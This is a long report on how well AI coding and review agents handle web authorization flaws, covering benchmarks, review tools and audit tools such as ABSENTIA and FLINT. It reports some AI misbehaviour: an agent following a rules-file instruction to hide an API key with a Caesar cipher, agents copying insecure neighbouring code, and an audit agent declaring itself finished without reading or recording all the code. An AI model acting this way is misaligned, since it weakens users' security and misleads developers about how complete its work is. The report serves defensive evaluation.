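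IOActive used automated pattern detectors to score code from tasks ranging from mobile applications to server configuration. Flood gives no access-control results by level of guidance. The closest figure is from the main test, where the requests didn't mention security. The detectors flagged broken access control in 50 of 54 Ruby samples, but they had no information about the intended policy. The report also gives three different averages for the main test (58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8%), so differences of a point or two mean little.

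### Reminders in benchmarks

BaxBench, the set of backend tasks described earlier, is a stricter test because it runs exploits against the running application. Vero and colleagues compared a general reminder to follow security best practices with an "oracle" reminder that named the weaknesses the exploits would target. The three reasoning models they examined improved considerably with the general reminder, but the other models didn't improve significantly. Vechev later found that a similar one-sentence hint substantially helped all three current agents on a related set of backend tasks. That set tests for incorrect authorization in 14 of its 24 scenarios, but the result again combines it with other weaknesses.

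Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, distinguishes two reasons a model might fail such a test. In a capability failure, the model can't write the protection. In a specification failure, it can write the protection but omits it because the task doesn't explicitly require it. To tell the two apart, Farinha selected requirements from a security manual for each of BaxBench's 28 scenarios and gave Claude Opus 4.5 those requirements along with the task.

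| Prompt | Backends that worked | Worked and resisted every exploit | Secure share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Oracle reminder | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements made working backends safer, but fewer backends worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only by one. Stricter code caused much of the loss. One backend required passwords of at least eight characters, but the benchmark's test user had the password `pass1`. A customer might welcome that rule, but an access check that is stricter than requested would lock out people who should get in. Farinha wrote the manual, ran each task once and doesn't separate authorization from other weaknesses, so this is weak evidence about owner checks.

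Better wording may also help. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that automatically optimized system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, reduced vulnerabilities in leading models' output by up to 48% and improved results on functional tests. But in SusVibes, where agents add features to existing projects, hints about the likely vulnerability hardly helped. This may be because, as Andročec suggests, security requirements work best when an agent is building from scratch and still has to choose the defaults, whereas an existing project already has them in place.

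### Rules files and existing code

Many projects contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. This file seems a natural place for security rules, but agents may also follow bad ones. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, the agent followed an instruction in `CLAUDE.md` to disguise a secret API key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed amount, and store it in the code.

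Telling an agent to match a project's existing style can also spread security flaws. In Vechev's backend tasks, insecure neighbouring applications lowered GLM 5.3's rate of correct and secure results by 4.5 percentage points, and by 9.0 when the request told the agent to follow their structure and style. Secure neighbouring applications raised this rate.

Telling agents to be careful not to copy bugs weakened both effects. Vechev infers that the warning made agents rely less on existing code in general, rather than copying only the good parts. Fixing old flaws before giving an agent new work may therefore be more effective than warning it about them. When Vechev introduced one kind of flaw at a time into the neighbouring code, the largest increases were in poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting. Incorrect authorization wasn't among them, possibly because permission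 rules differ more between applications.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes a more direct test of rules files, in which the file was the only difference between modes. The 36 tasks come from C and C++ projects, and a solution counts as secure if an input known to crash the program no longer does, so the tasks don't involve permissions.

### Stating who may do what

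All of these reminders leave the agent to guess the intended policy. Even the instruction that users may act only on their own resources, which sounds specific, is wrong for accountants who share a ledger. A stated policy for the project tracker might instead look like this:

- Members may read every task in their own company.
- Members may edit a task only if it is assigned to them.
- Administrators may edit or delete any task in their own company.
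- Searches, exports and background jobs follow the same rules.

The closest test of whether models preserve such rules is in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026). Models translated access policies from ordinary language into Rego, a language for rules that software can enforce. When they translated directly, the Rego code omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that had one, and it omitted 44% of conditions on a record's status. In one typical error, a policy that gave access to "the assigned nurse" became a rule that ran without errors and checked the caller's role, but admitted every nurse.

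In the text-to-SQL experiment described earlier, by contrast, the two strongest models rarely broke a stated policy, but that task involved one query at a time. In whole applications, Tenzai's agents broke complicated rules even when the prompts stated them. An agent that is given a policy doesn't have to guess it, but still has to translate it into code correctly and apply it on every route. The guard that missed eleven old handlers is an example of failure at the last step.

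We don't know how much a written access policy helps, because none of these studies had agents build the same application with and without one and then tested what different accounts could access. A written policy is useful even if the agent disobeys it, because a tester can turn each sentence into requests that check it. To test the second rule above, a member tries to edit a task assigned to a colleague, which the tracker should refuse, and then one of their own, which it should accept.

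## Whether review agents catch the flaw in a pull request

Some teams have a second AI system check the code the first one wrote. These review agents, which read a proposed change or a codebase and report flaws, are now common. GitHub's Copilot code review accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

When a review agent examines a pull request, it receives the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes with a little unchanged code around them. It also receives the author's description, and many agents can open other files in the repository. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, write this input as

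x = (S, Δ, m)

where S is a copy of the repository, Δ is the diff and m is the text that describes the change. An agent without S has to judge the change from whatever the diff happens to show.

Reading the lines a pull request adds is often enough to catch SQL injection, because the dangerous line is usually among them. A missing owner filter is harder to catch this way because it is code that was left out, and the rule that requires it may be in a file the pull request doesn't touch.

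### An export route that looks like its neighbour

Suppose the project tracker already lets users export their company's tasks, and an assistant adds an export of people. The diff changes one file, `routes.py`:

```diff
 @app.get("/tasks/export")
 @login_required
 def export_tasks():
     return to_csv(Task.query.all())

+@app.get("/people/export")
+@login_required
+def export_people():
+    return to_csv(Person.query.all())
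```

The new route matches the old one line for line, and the description, "Add CSV export for people", is accurate. The problem is in `models.py`, which the pull request leaves unchanged:

```python
class Task(TenantModel):
    title = Text()

class Person(Model):
    # Not filtered by tenant.
    # Routes must call Person.for_tenant().
    phone = Text()
```

The task export uses `TenantModel`, which adds the tenant filter to every query, so it returns only tasks from the caller's company. The new route uses `Model`, which doesn't add the filter, so it returns every person in the database and lets someone at Ash download Birch's phone numbers.

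To notice this, a reviewer has to read several things outside the diff:

- the definition of `Person`, which lacks the filter
- `TenantModel`, which explains why the task export is safe
- `login_required`, to confirm that it checks only for a login
- the database's policies, because row-level security on `people` would make the route harmless
- some evidence of the intended policy, such as the comment in `models.py`

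The comment makes this case easier than many real ones. Without it, the reviewer would have to find other routes that use `Person` and infer the rule from them.

### Pull requests that introduced flaws at Airbnb

The closest test of this task is *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, by two Airbnb employees, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026). They collected 40 pull requests that had each introduced a confirmed vulnerability into Airbnb's code. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's engineers had found the vulnerabilities. Authorization problems were heavily over-represented among them, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

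The review agent used the same instructions Airbnb uses in production. It received the diff and could open files, list folders and search for files by name. Another AI system compared the review agent's report with the original record of the vulnerability and judged whether acting on the report would have largely removed the flaw.

| Model | Flaws found (of 40) | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
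|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 52.5% | 37.5–67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 32.5% | 20.1–48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% | 8.7–32.0% |

The evidence for the ranking is weak because each model ran only once, GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers' records of what the agents did are more informative than the ranking.

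For 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 opened no files and returned an empty report. These were mostly small diffs, such as a one-line parameter change or a new feature flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off). Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri write that changes like these are the most common source of authorization flaws. An agent that opened no files could only guess at the flaw in the people export.

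Sonnet 4.6 explored much more but sometimes stopped too early. It would notice a risky piece of code, find an authorization check on a neighbouring method and assume the check covered both. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the task export. In another case, both Sonnet and GPT-5.5 noticed code that bypassed an authorization check. Sonnet called the code unconventional, while GPT-5.5 worked out that a caller who hadn't logged in could perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

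The instructions probably suppressed some correct findings too. They told the agent to report only problems the diff introduced, to leave out anything below 0.7 confidence, and to prefer missing a theoretical issue to creating noise. Sonnet reported no problems at all in 74% of the cases it missed. All three models found more when they searched whole repositories under broader instructions, but that test changed both the task and the wording, so the effect of each is unclear.

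All three models also consistently missed flaws that exposed an internal-only field in a response. This is the property-level failure described earlier, such as when an internal credit rating reaches a customer's browser. The code alone doesn't show which fields are internal.

Reviewing real pull requests may be harder than reviewing these 40 cases. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri left out flaws created across several pull requests, such as when one pull request adds faulty code behind a feature flag and another turns the flag on. An agent that reviews one change at a time may miss such a flaw because the code doesn't look exploitable while the flag is off, and turning it on looks routine.

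### SecPRBench: 265 flaws in systems code

Yang and colleagues tested newer models on many more changes in SecPRBench, a benchmark they released in October 2026. It contains 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine projects, including the Firefox browser, the OpenSSL encryption library and the SQLite database. All nine are systems software written in C, C++ or Rust, so the results apply to web authorization only by analogy.

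Public vulnerability records usually identify the change that fixed a flaw, but not the one that caused it. Yang and colleagues had an AI agent find the change that probably caused each flaw, then checked most of the results by running the same attack on three versions of the code. The attack had to fail before that change, succeed after it, and fail again after the fix. Automatic checks settled 217 cases, and people decided the other 48.

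Eight models then reviewed every change. They could read the repository but not its history or the web. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as judge, credited a report only if it explained the root cause of the flaw. The last column of the table shows how often each model still reported something after the flaw was fixed.

| Model | Recall | Average findings per flawed change | Repaired changes with at least one finding |
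|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | 75.8% |

The top four are statistically tied. All eight models missed 23 of the flaws.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. After one nine-line change to curl, a data transfer tool, the program kept a pointer to memory it later released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four described a memory leak, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT models described a logic bug. A comparable miss in the people export would be a warning that the exported file could grow too large.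 The author might then add a size limit and leave Birch's phone numbers exposed.

Average recall was 51.5% on logic errors and 73.1% on memory-safety flaws. About a third of the logic errors came from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which was the hardest project overall, but every model also did worse on logic errors than on memory-safety flaws outside V8. A missing owner filter is more like a logic error than a memory-safety flaw, because recognizing it usually requires knowing what the program is supposed to do.

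Recall also fell when explaining a flaw required more files, from 69.6% for one file to 38.5% for five or more. Larger diffs don't fully explain the drop, because it also appeared among diffs of similar size. A flaw in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, has the same structure as the one in the people export. A changed function expected table numbers counted one way, but an unchanged caller still supplied numbers counted another way, so a reviewer had to read both to see the flaw.

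Web authorization could be harder to review than these cases, because the reviewer also needs to know a business's rules, or easier, because most web applications are smaller and simpler than a browser. Recall on tenant filters could therefore differ from the 78% found here. The improvement between models is more likely to carry over to web authorization. GPT-6 sol found 67.4% of the logic errors, compared with 43.0% for GPT-5.6 sol with the same tools and settings, so current models would probably do better on Airbnb's pull requests than the three older ones did.

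### What a security tool adds to the model

A model needs a program, called a harness, to supply its tools and manage the steps of its work. Yang and colleagues compared two harnesses built for security with the general coding tools from their main test, keeping the model the same in each comparison.

| | GPT-5.6 sol, general tool | GPT-5.6 sol, Codex Security | Opus 5.5, general tool | Opus 5.5, Defending Code |
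|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 55.8% | 47.5% | 73.8% | 81.5% |
| Average findings per change | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Estimated cost per review | $0.74 (mean) | $3.74 (mean) | $0.35 (median) | $3.65 (median) |

OpenAI's Codex Security had 8.3 percentage points lower recall than the general tool. It missed 31 flaws that the general tool found, and in 21 of those cases it returned an empty report. The empty reports may reflect a deliberate trade-off, because a scanner designed for everyday changes, most of which are harmless, has to limit false alarms. SecPRBench gives no credit for limiting them.

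Anthropic's Defending Code raised recall by 7.7 points over the general tool on the 260 changes where both reviews were completed. It found 31 flaws that the general tool missed and missed 11 that the general tool found. It also gave developers more than three times as much to read. For six flaws that none of the eight models had found with a general tool, its successful reports each contained 14 to 32 findings. It may not have helped developers who read only the first finding, because that finding identified the flaw in at most 54.6% of changes with either tool.

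The harnesses also differed in their instructions and computing budgets, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the design caused the difference in results. A product's security label is weak evidence of how many flaws it will find.

### Blocking a change without identifying its flaw

Many tests of reviewers measure only whether the reviewer objected to a bad change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, show why this can mislead. In one pull request they examined, users could supply the identifier of a saved run, and a function that the pull request didn't change looked up the run without checking that it belonged to the current project. This is the same kind of failure as the invoice bug. A reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the access flaw in place.

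Chen and colleagues therefore score three things separately. V records whether the reviewer blocked the change, I whether it identified the target flaw, and E whether it supported the diagnosis with evidence from the repository. A block counts as attributable only if all three hold:

A = V ∧ I ∧ E

They applied this to CodeRabbit, the commercial reviewer, on 31 flawed pull requests, counting any critical or major security finding as a block.

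| | Blocked | Identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 changes | 24 | 16 |
| The 14 in which a required check or update was missing | 9 | 3 |

CodeRabbit blocked 77% of the pull requests in the full set, but 52% of its reviews identified the flaw, so counting blocks alone would overstate how often it caught the flaw. In the group most similar to missing owner filters, six of its nine blocks were for some other reason.

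These figures aren't a fair rating of the products on access control. Chen and colleagues were also presenting their own reviewer, which had discovered the flaws in 12 of the 31 cases. The group of 14 includes missing input checks and state updates as well as missing ownership checks.

SecPRBench shows the same scoring problem. The models earned credit for a correct explanation in 63.3% of reviews of flawed changes. If Yang and colleagues had instead credited every report that pointed to the right file, the models would have been credited with finding the flaw in 74.9% of reviews of the repaired changes, where it no longer existed.

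Blocking a pull request for the wrong reason can still help if it makes a person look closely at the change. It helps less when a coding agent wrote the change, fixes only what the review mentions, and resubmits it.

### Copilot code review in 2025 and since

An early test of a commercial reviewer gave very poor results. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, submitted seven sets of code with known vulnerabilities as pull requests while the product was in public preview. Copilot wrote fewer than 20 comments in total, most of them about spelling or minor style issues. On WebGoat.NET, a deliberately insecure web application, it reviewed 1,011 files and made one comment, about a typo.

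One of the seven, dvws-node, is a practice application that contains insecure direct object references and other access-control flaws. Copilot reviewed 46 of its 50 files and made no comments. When Amro and Alalfi asked for another review, Copilot made seven comments. Some concerned password fields and input cleaning, but none explicitly named a vulnerability.

Some of the pull requests in the test contained entire applications, and a reviewer might do better on a change of ordinary size. The product has also changed a great deal. In October 2025 GitHub previewed a version that looks up related code elsewhere in the project, which a reviewer would need to do to find the `Person` class, and made it generally available in March 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) promises better findings with less noise but contains no measurements.

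Teams can now also give the reviewer their own rules. In June 2026, GitHub made Copilot code review read a repository's `AGENTS.md` file, where a team could write that routes must call `Person.for_tenant()`. A month later, the reviewer gained general access to outside sources such as issue trackers and documentation (GitHub's *Copilot code review*, 2026), which might already contain an access policy. In August, GitHub extended the full review to pull requests from Copilot's coding agent. Automatic reviews of those pull requests had previously been limited.

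Developers can also run a separate `/security-review` command before they submit a change. GitHub introduced the command in June 2026 and listed broken access control among the 11 categories of flaw it looks for. In July, GitHub added the command to its Copilot app and gave a shorter list of examples that doesn't mention access control.

The 2025 result therefore doesn't describe the current product. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test, so the effect of these changes on access-control flaws is unknown.

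### Product comparisons and false alarms

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish their own comparisons. Tenki's *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 122 bugs in 50 pull requests and ranks Tenki first, with 84 bugs caught, 1.9 times as many as the next-best product. Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark* (2026) covers 67 bugs and ranks Entelligence first. Both used bugs from the same five open-source projects. The publishers have an interest in the result, and the benchmarks also mix different kinds of bugs. Entelligence's include race conditions, changes that break other software, logic errors and security flaws, so a product could score well without catching a missing owner filter.

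Some evidence about false alarms comes from everyday use, but it covers comments of every kind, not just those about authorization. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit's review comments. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%, often because the suggestion was invalid or didn't fit the project's practices. A rejected comment isn't always wrong, since a developer who doesn't see why a tenant filter matters might dismiss a correct warning.

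False alarms can outnumber correct ones when most changes are harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pull requests introduce an authorization flaw. A reviewer that finds half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other changes will raise 10 correct alarms and 49 false ones, a precision of 17%. Developers who see about five false warnings for every real one may stop reading them. The Airbnb test didn't measure precision. SecPRBench didn't either, because a finding on a repaired change may be a different, real flaw rather than a false alarm.

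No sound public test measures how often current review products catch access-control flaws in ordinary web pull requests and how often they raise false alarms about them. Until one exists, a team shouldn't treat a review with no findings as evidence that a change's authorization is correct. On Airbnb's pull requests, even the best of the three models missed nearly half the flaws, and newer models still miss many logic errors in systems code.

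Giving the review agent access to the repository and writing down the access rules should help, because both supply information that the diff lacks. Written rules are untested in access-control review, but a related result supports the idea. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three review agents with full repository access on instruction files for coding agents. They raised at most 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. They did best at spotting outdated instructions, which they could check against the repository, and the paper suggests that they missed concerns that depended on knowledge in developers' heads. Unwritten access rules are also knowledge that only developers have.

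A company that keeps records of its authorization bugs can also test a review agent by running it on the pull requests that introduced those bugs and counting how many it identifies, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did. To measure false alarms, the company would also need to run the agent on recent changes with no known flaws and have a person check every warning, since some of those changes may contain undiscovered flaws.

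## Searching a whole codebase for missing checks

To find flaws already in an application, a team has to search the whole codebase for missing checks, because reviewing new pull requests covers only new changes. Duarte and colleagues tested ways of doing this search on 25 open-source web applications with a median of 220 routes and 151,000 lines of backend code.

The control was an AI agent that was given each repository and asked to audit everything. The agent could take 200 turns but used only 59 on average. In 24 of 30 runs it declared itself finished, and in the other six it filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. It found 3 of 30 known flaws. It made only about six reports per application, and a second model confirmed 73.6% of them. But the agent had read only part of the code and kept no record of what it had skipped, so a developer couldn't tell a safe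 route from an unread one.

### Going route by route

ABSENTIA, the tool that Duarte and colleagues presented in October 2026, sends agents through an application in a fixed order. It reads only source code, so nobody has to run the application or create accounts. The steps below show how it would handle the project tracker's faulty people export.

1. Agents map the application. One identifies the framework, the database and the login library, and works out whether access depends on ownership, roles or both. Two others write search patterns for the way this particular application declares routes, reads requests, checks permissions and queries its database. ABSENTIA runs the patterns over the code and lists every route they match, with the code behind it.
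2. A separate agent takes each route, reads its handler and the code it calls, and writes down what the route must guarantee. For the export, one guarantee is that the file contains only people from the caller's company.
3. The agent looks for the code that enforces each guarantee. Here it would open the `Person` class and see that it has no tenant filter.
4. The agent tries to describe a request that the application would accept but the guarantee forbids. Someone at Ash who requests `/people/export` would receive Birch's phone numbers, so the agent reports the guarantee, the lines of code, the request and the effect. If the code enforces every guarantee, it reports nothing.

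Each guarantee is the agent's guess at the intended policy, based on the data model and the rest of the code, so it can miss unwritten rules.

A further stage looks for routes that are harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, one route might let callers choose the name of an uploaded file, while another serves files from the same folder without checking them. None of the flaws in the main test required this stage to find.

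### Thirty disclosed flaws

Duarte and colleagues built a detection benchmark called BAC-Bench for the main test. It is unrelated to the repair benchmark of the same name that another group released in the same month. The detection benchmark contains 30 publicly disclosed authorization flaws from the 25 applications, which are written in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. Half are insecure direct object references, like the invoice bug, and ten are missing authorization checks. A security researcher checked each flaw against its public advisory and the code that fixed it.

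Each flaw comes with a vulnerable and a fixed version of the application. Under paired scoring, a tool gets credit only if it reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one. Otherwise, a tool could score well by flagging every query that fetches an invoice, even queries that filter by owner.

An automatic filter first discarded reports about unrelated code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the remaining reports, with the tools' names hidden, to the description of the flaw to judge whether each tool had found it. A person repeated 85 of these judgments and agreed with 81.

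| Tool | Found in the vulnerable version | Credited under paired scoring |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Semgrep | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

ABSENTIA's recall was 63%, but with only 30 flaws the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 78%. The undirected agent's interval is about 3% to 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Both intervals treat the flaws as independent, although three came from one project and three from another. All 30 flaws had already been found in open-source software, so recall on a company's private code could be quite different.

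The two static analysers failed even though they scanned all the code. Semgrep raised 6,398 alerts on the vulnerable versions, an average of 213 per version. Only 66 concerned the right files or routes, and none described the flaw. The analysers have authorization rules, but these check whether a framework's usual guard is present, not whether it is the right guard for the record.

A second test shows why paired scoring matters. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, ran Semgrep with access-control rules on 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. It flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions, which looks like modest success, but it also flagged 16.2% of the fixed ones. It told the two versions apart in only 1% of cases. (These are averages across projects, so that one project with many flaws doesn't dominate.)

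### Why ABSENTIA found more

Duarte and colleagues added the parts of ABSENTIA one at a time, using the same model throughout.

| Configuration | Flaws found | Reports per application | Share a second model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, which must state the guarantee and the forbidden request | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

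Nearly all the improvement came from examining every route. This also takes far more computing, which could account for some of the gain. But a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped the undirected agent much, since it usually stopped long before using up the one it had.

When the agent had to state a guarantee and a request that breaks it, it found only one more flaw, a difference that could be chance. The requirement's clearest benefit was cutting the number of reports by a third, but the remaining reports may not be more accurate. A security reviewer who checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts confirmed 42% of the reports made with the requirement and 43% of those made without it.

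Of the 11 flaws ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes missing from its map. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but didn't report the flaw. Replacing the inexpensive model, MiniMax-2.5, with Claude Sonnet 5 recovered none of the three missing routes. On the 27 mapped routes, Sonnet 5 found 22 flaws to MiniMax's 19, though it missed one that MiniMax had caught. A gain that small could be ordinary variation between runs. Stronger models have come out since Sonnet 5, but they would also miss flaws on routes that aren't on the map.

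Duarte and colleagues measured that variation by running ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight smallest cases. A single run found 68% of the flaws on average. The five runs together found 75%, and 50% turned up in every run. Six of the eight cases gave the same result every time, so running ABSENTIA again would have added little. The larger cases had only one run each, and other tools may vary more. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, a guide to a similar AI framework, recommends repeated runs because a second one can occasionally give entirely different results.

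### The work left for a person

ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per application. If the reviewer's rate of 42% applied to all of them, about 32 would be sound and 45 would be false alarms. At the model's rate of 51%, about 39 would be sound. Someone would have to read between two and two and a half reports to find each sound one.

A run cost about $0.20 per route, with a median total of $44 and a range from $2 to $316. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per report, reading all 77 would take almost 13 hours and cost much more than the run. ABSENTIA also gives most of its reports its highest confidence rating, so the ratings don't help the reviewer decide where to start.

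The 42% is a rough guide. It comes from a sample of 73 reports split between two configurations, and the reviewer was one of the paper's authors. A report counted as sound if the code supported it, which is a weaker standard than requiring a working attack. Duarte and colleagues haven't yet sorted through the remaining reports, which they describe as candidates rather than vulnerabilities.

Later runs can cost less because ABSENTIA reuses its verdict on any route whose code hasn't changed. It could reuse 37% of its verdicts in the median case, but none in eight of the 30 cases, because the change affected a file that most routes depend on.

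### What Semgrep found in coding agents

Semgrep's maker has also tested how well coding agents find authorization flaws. It sells a competing AI product, so its comparisons warrant some caution, but in its early studies it explains in unusual detail why the agents raise false alarms.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested the two agents on 11 large Python web applications. Semgrep's researchers reviewed more than 400 findings by hand, and only 14% of Claude Code's findings, across all types of flaw, were real. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) examines the reports of insecure direct object references (IDORs) from that work and adds a newer Codex model. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, made 59 such reports, of which 13 (22%) were real. Codex did worse, with 2 real flaws in 44 reports from GPT-5-Codex and none in 5 from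 the older o4-mini.

Claude Code's accuracy depended on where the application kept its permission check.

| Where the check was | Real flaws among Claude Code's reports |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 |
| In middleware or the framework | 0 of 18 |

The rows add up to 14 real flaws, although Semgrep's total is 13. In 37 of the 59 reports, the relevant check was elsewhere in the application, and all 37 were wrong. A shared query layer has advantages, but it puts the check where this agent was worst at finding it.

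The prompt may have encouraged the agent to report more weak cases, because it stated that several of these flaws had already been reported in the application.

Claude Code did find a subtle flaw in Indico, a system for managing conferences. In simplified form, the code was:

```python
def export_user(self, user):
    user = User.get(self._user_id)
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):
        raise HTTPAPIError("No access", 403)
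    return [UserSchema().dump(user)]
```

At first, `user` is the person making the request. The second line replaces that value with the person whose record the requester wants. The check then tests whether this second person may edit their own account, so it always passes. Everything needed to spot the mistake is in one function.

These results come from 2025 models, and Semgrep has since published updates. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) measures detection of object-reference flaws by F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude Code scored 32%, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 39%, and Semgrep's own product scored 53–61%. In a later comparison on 275 hand-labelled cases, Semgrep reports recall of 59.9% for its product, 13.9% for Claude Security with Anthropic's Mythos model and 11.3% for OpenAI's Codex Security.

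Semgrep sells a product that uses conventional analysis to decide where the model should look. According to Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), models searching alone miss up to 90% of endpoints, the addresses at which an application answers requests. This agrees with the coverage finding of Duarte and colleagues, who did not sell such a product.

The size of Semgrep's lead is much less certain, because the company built both the benchmark and the winning product. *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep's audit of its own benchmark, gives the product a recall of only 0.21 per scan, still the highest of the systems compared. In the audit, leading models reported almost the same flaws on every scan but found few of the flaws in the benchmark. Repeated scans by their 2025 predecessors overlapped only partly. More consistent results could make a team overconfident, since a second scan that finds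 nothing new may have missed the same flaws as the first.

### Letting a model propose and a program decide

A model can also miss a flaw because the code contains a check that looks right. Yang, Kang and colleagues found the following one in a business-intelligence platform, shown here in simplified form:

```ts
async deleteToken(account, tokenId) {
  const ability = abilityFor(account);
  const token = subject('Token',
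    { userId: account.user.id, tokenId });
  if (ability.cannot('delete', token))
    throw new ForbiddenError();
  await db('tokens').delete().where('id', tokenId);
}
```

The code checks whether the caller may delete the token described by `token`, but it sets the owner to the caller's own user number instead of looking up the real owner. The check therefore always passes, and anyone who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete it. The researchers showed this code to a model and asked for authorization flaws, and it reported none. When they asked whether the deletion was restricted, it cited this check.

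Their tool, FLINT, divides the work between a model and a conventional program. For each endpoint, the model lists the records that a request can select, what the code does to them, and any guards that restrict the caller. FLINT doesn't verify the listed records and operations, because a mistaken entry can only cause a false alarm. It counts a guard only if the conventional program can verify it in the code.

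To verify a guard, the program traces where each value came from, such as the logged-in caller, the request or a stored record. The guard must check the caller's authority over the record in question, stop the request if the check fails, and require enough authority for the operation. The authority levels are none (0), read (1), write (2) and full (3). Reading a record requires level 1, and creating, changing or deleting one requires level 2.

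Let need be the level an operation requires. Let A⁻ be the caller's authority when only verified guards count, and A⁺ the authority when guards that the program could neither verify nor refute count too. Leaving out some special cases, the verdict is:

- cleared, if A⁻ ≥ need
- a finding, if A⁺ < need
- a lead that someone has to investigate, otherwise

For the token, the program rejects the guard because no value in the check came from the stored record. Both A⁻ and A⁺ are 0 and deletion requires 2, so FLINT reports a finding. The model may cite another guard in response, but the program has to verify that one too.

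FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular applications. The researchers confirmed each flaw with a working attack on their own copy of the application, using two low-privilege accounts. The most common causes were a check on the wrong object (41 flaws) and no check at all (40).

They also compared FLINT with coding agents on the 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. Every system in this table used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

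| System | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the fixed version | Told them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model shown only the relevant code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT, all findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

The agents beat FLINT even though its developers had refined it on the same data. They also caught most checks that looked right but were too weak. The researchers took 31 real fixes and weakened each one so that the attack worked again, for example by requiring only read permission for a deletion. Codex flagged 30 of the weakened versions, Claude Code 27 and FLINT 24, although the differences from FLINT could be due to chance. The model that saw only the relevant code flagged 14.

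These agents did far better than Duarte and colleagues' undirected agent, which found 10% of the flaws. The two studies used different models and flaws, but Yang, Kang and colleagues also told each agent which endpoint to examine. Together, the studies suggest that an ordinary agent can judge endpoints fairly well if something else makes sure it examines every one.

FLINT's main advantage is that a model's false claims can't make it clear an unguarded access. When researchers gave it 2,926 false claims about guards, it cleared none of the accesses they knew to be unguarded. But this protection covers only the accesses the model has listed. In five whole applications, about 3% of the handlers that FLINT cleared may have contained an access missing from the list.

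FLINT also creates a lot of work for reviewers. It reported a finding in 385 of the 786 handlers in those five applications, or 49%. It sorts findings by priority, and the researchers read all 24 in the category where the model's output acknowledged a flaw and described an attack. Eight were real or plausible, seven had little impact, and nine weren't flaws. At about $0.006 per endpoint, FLINT is much cheaper to run than ABSENTIA, but the reviewer's time probably matters more.

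### Reading ownership from the database

The table structure of an application's relational database often shows who owns which data. *MOCGuard* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used that structure, without a language model, to find missing owner checks in Java applications.

MOCGuard looks for the table of users, which it recognizes by columns such as `username` and `password`. It then follows the links from other tables. If `orders` has a `user_id` column that points to the users table, each order has an owner. A table of order items may have no such column. But if the code looks up a user's orders and then uses the order numbers to fetch items, MOCGuard infers that the items have owners.

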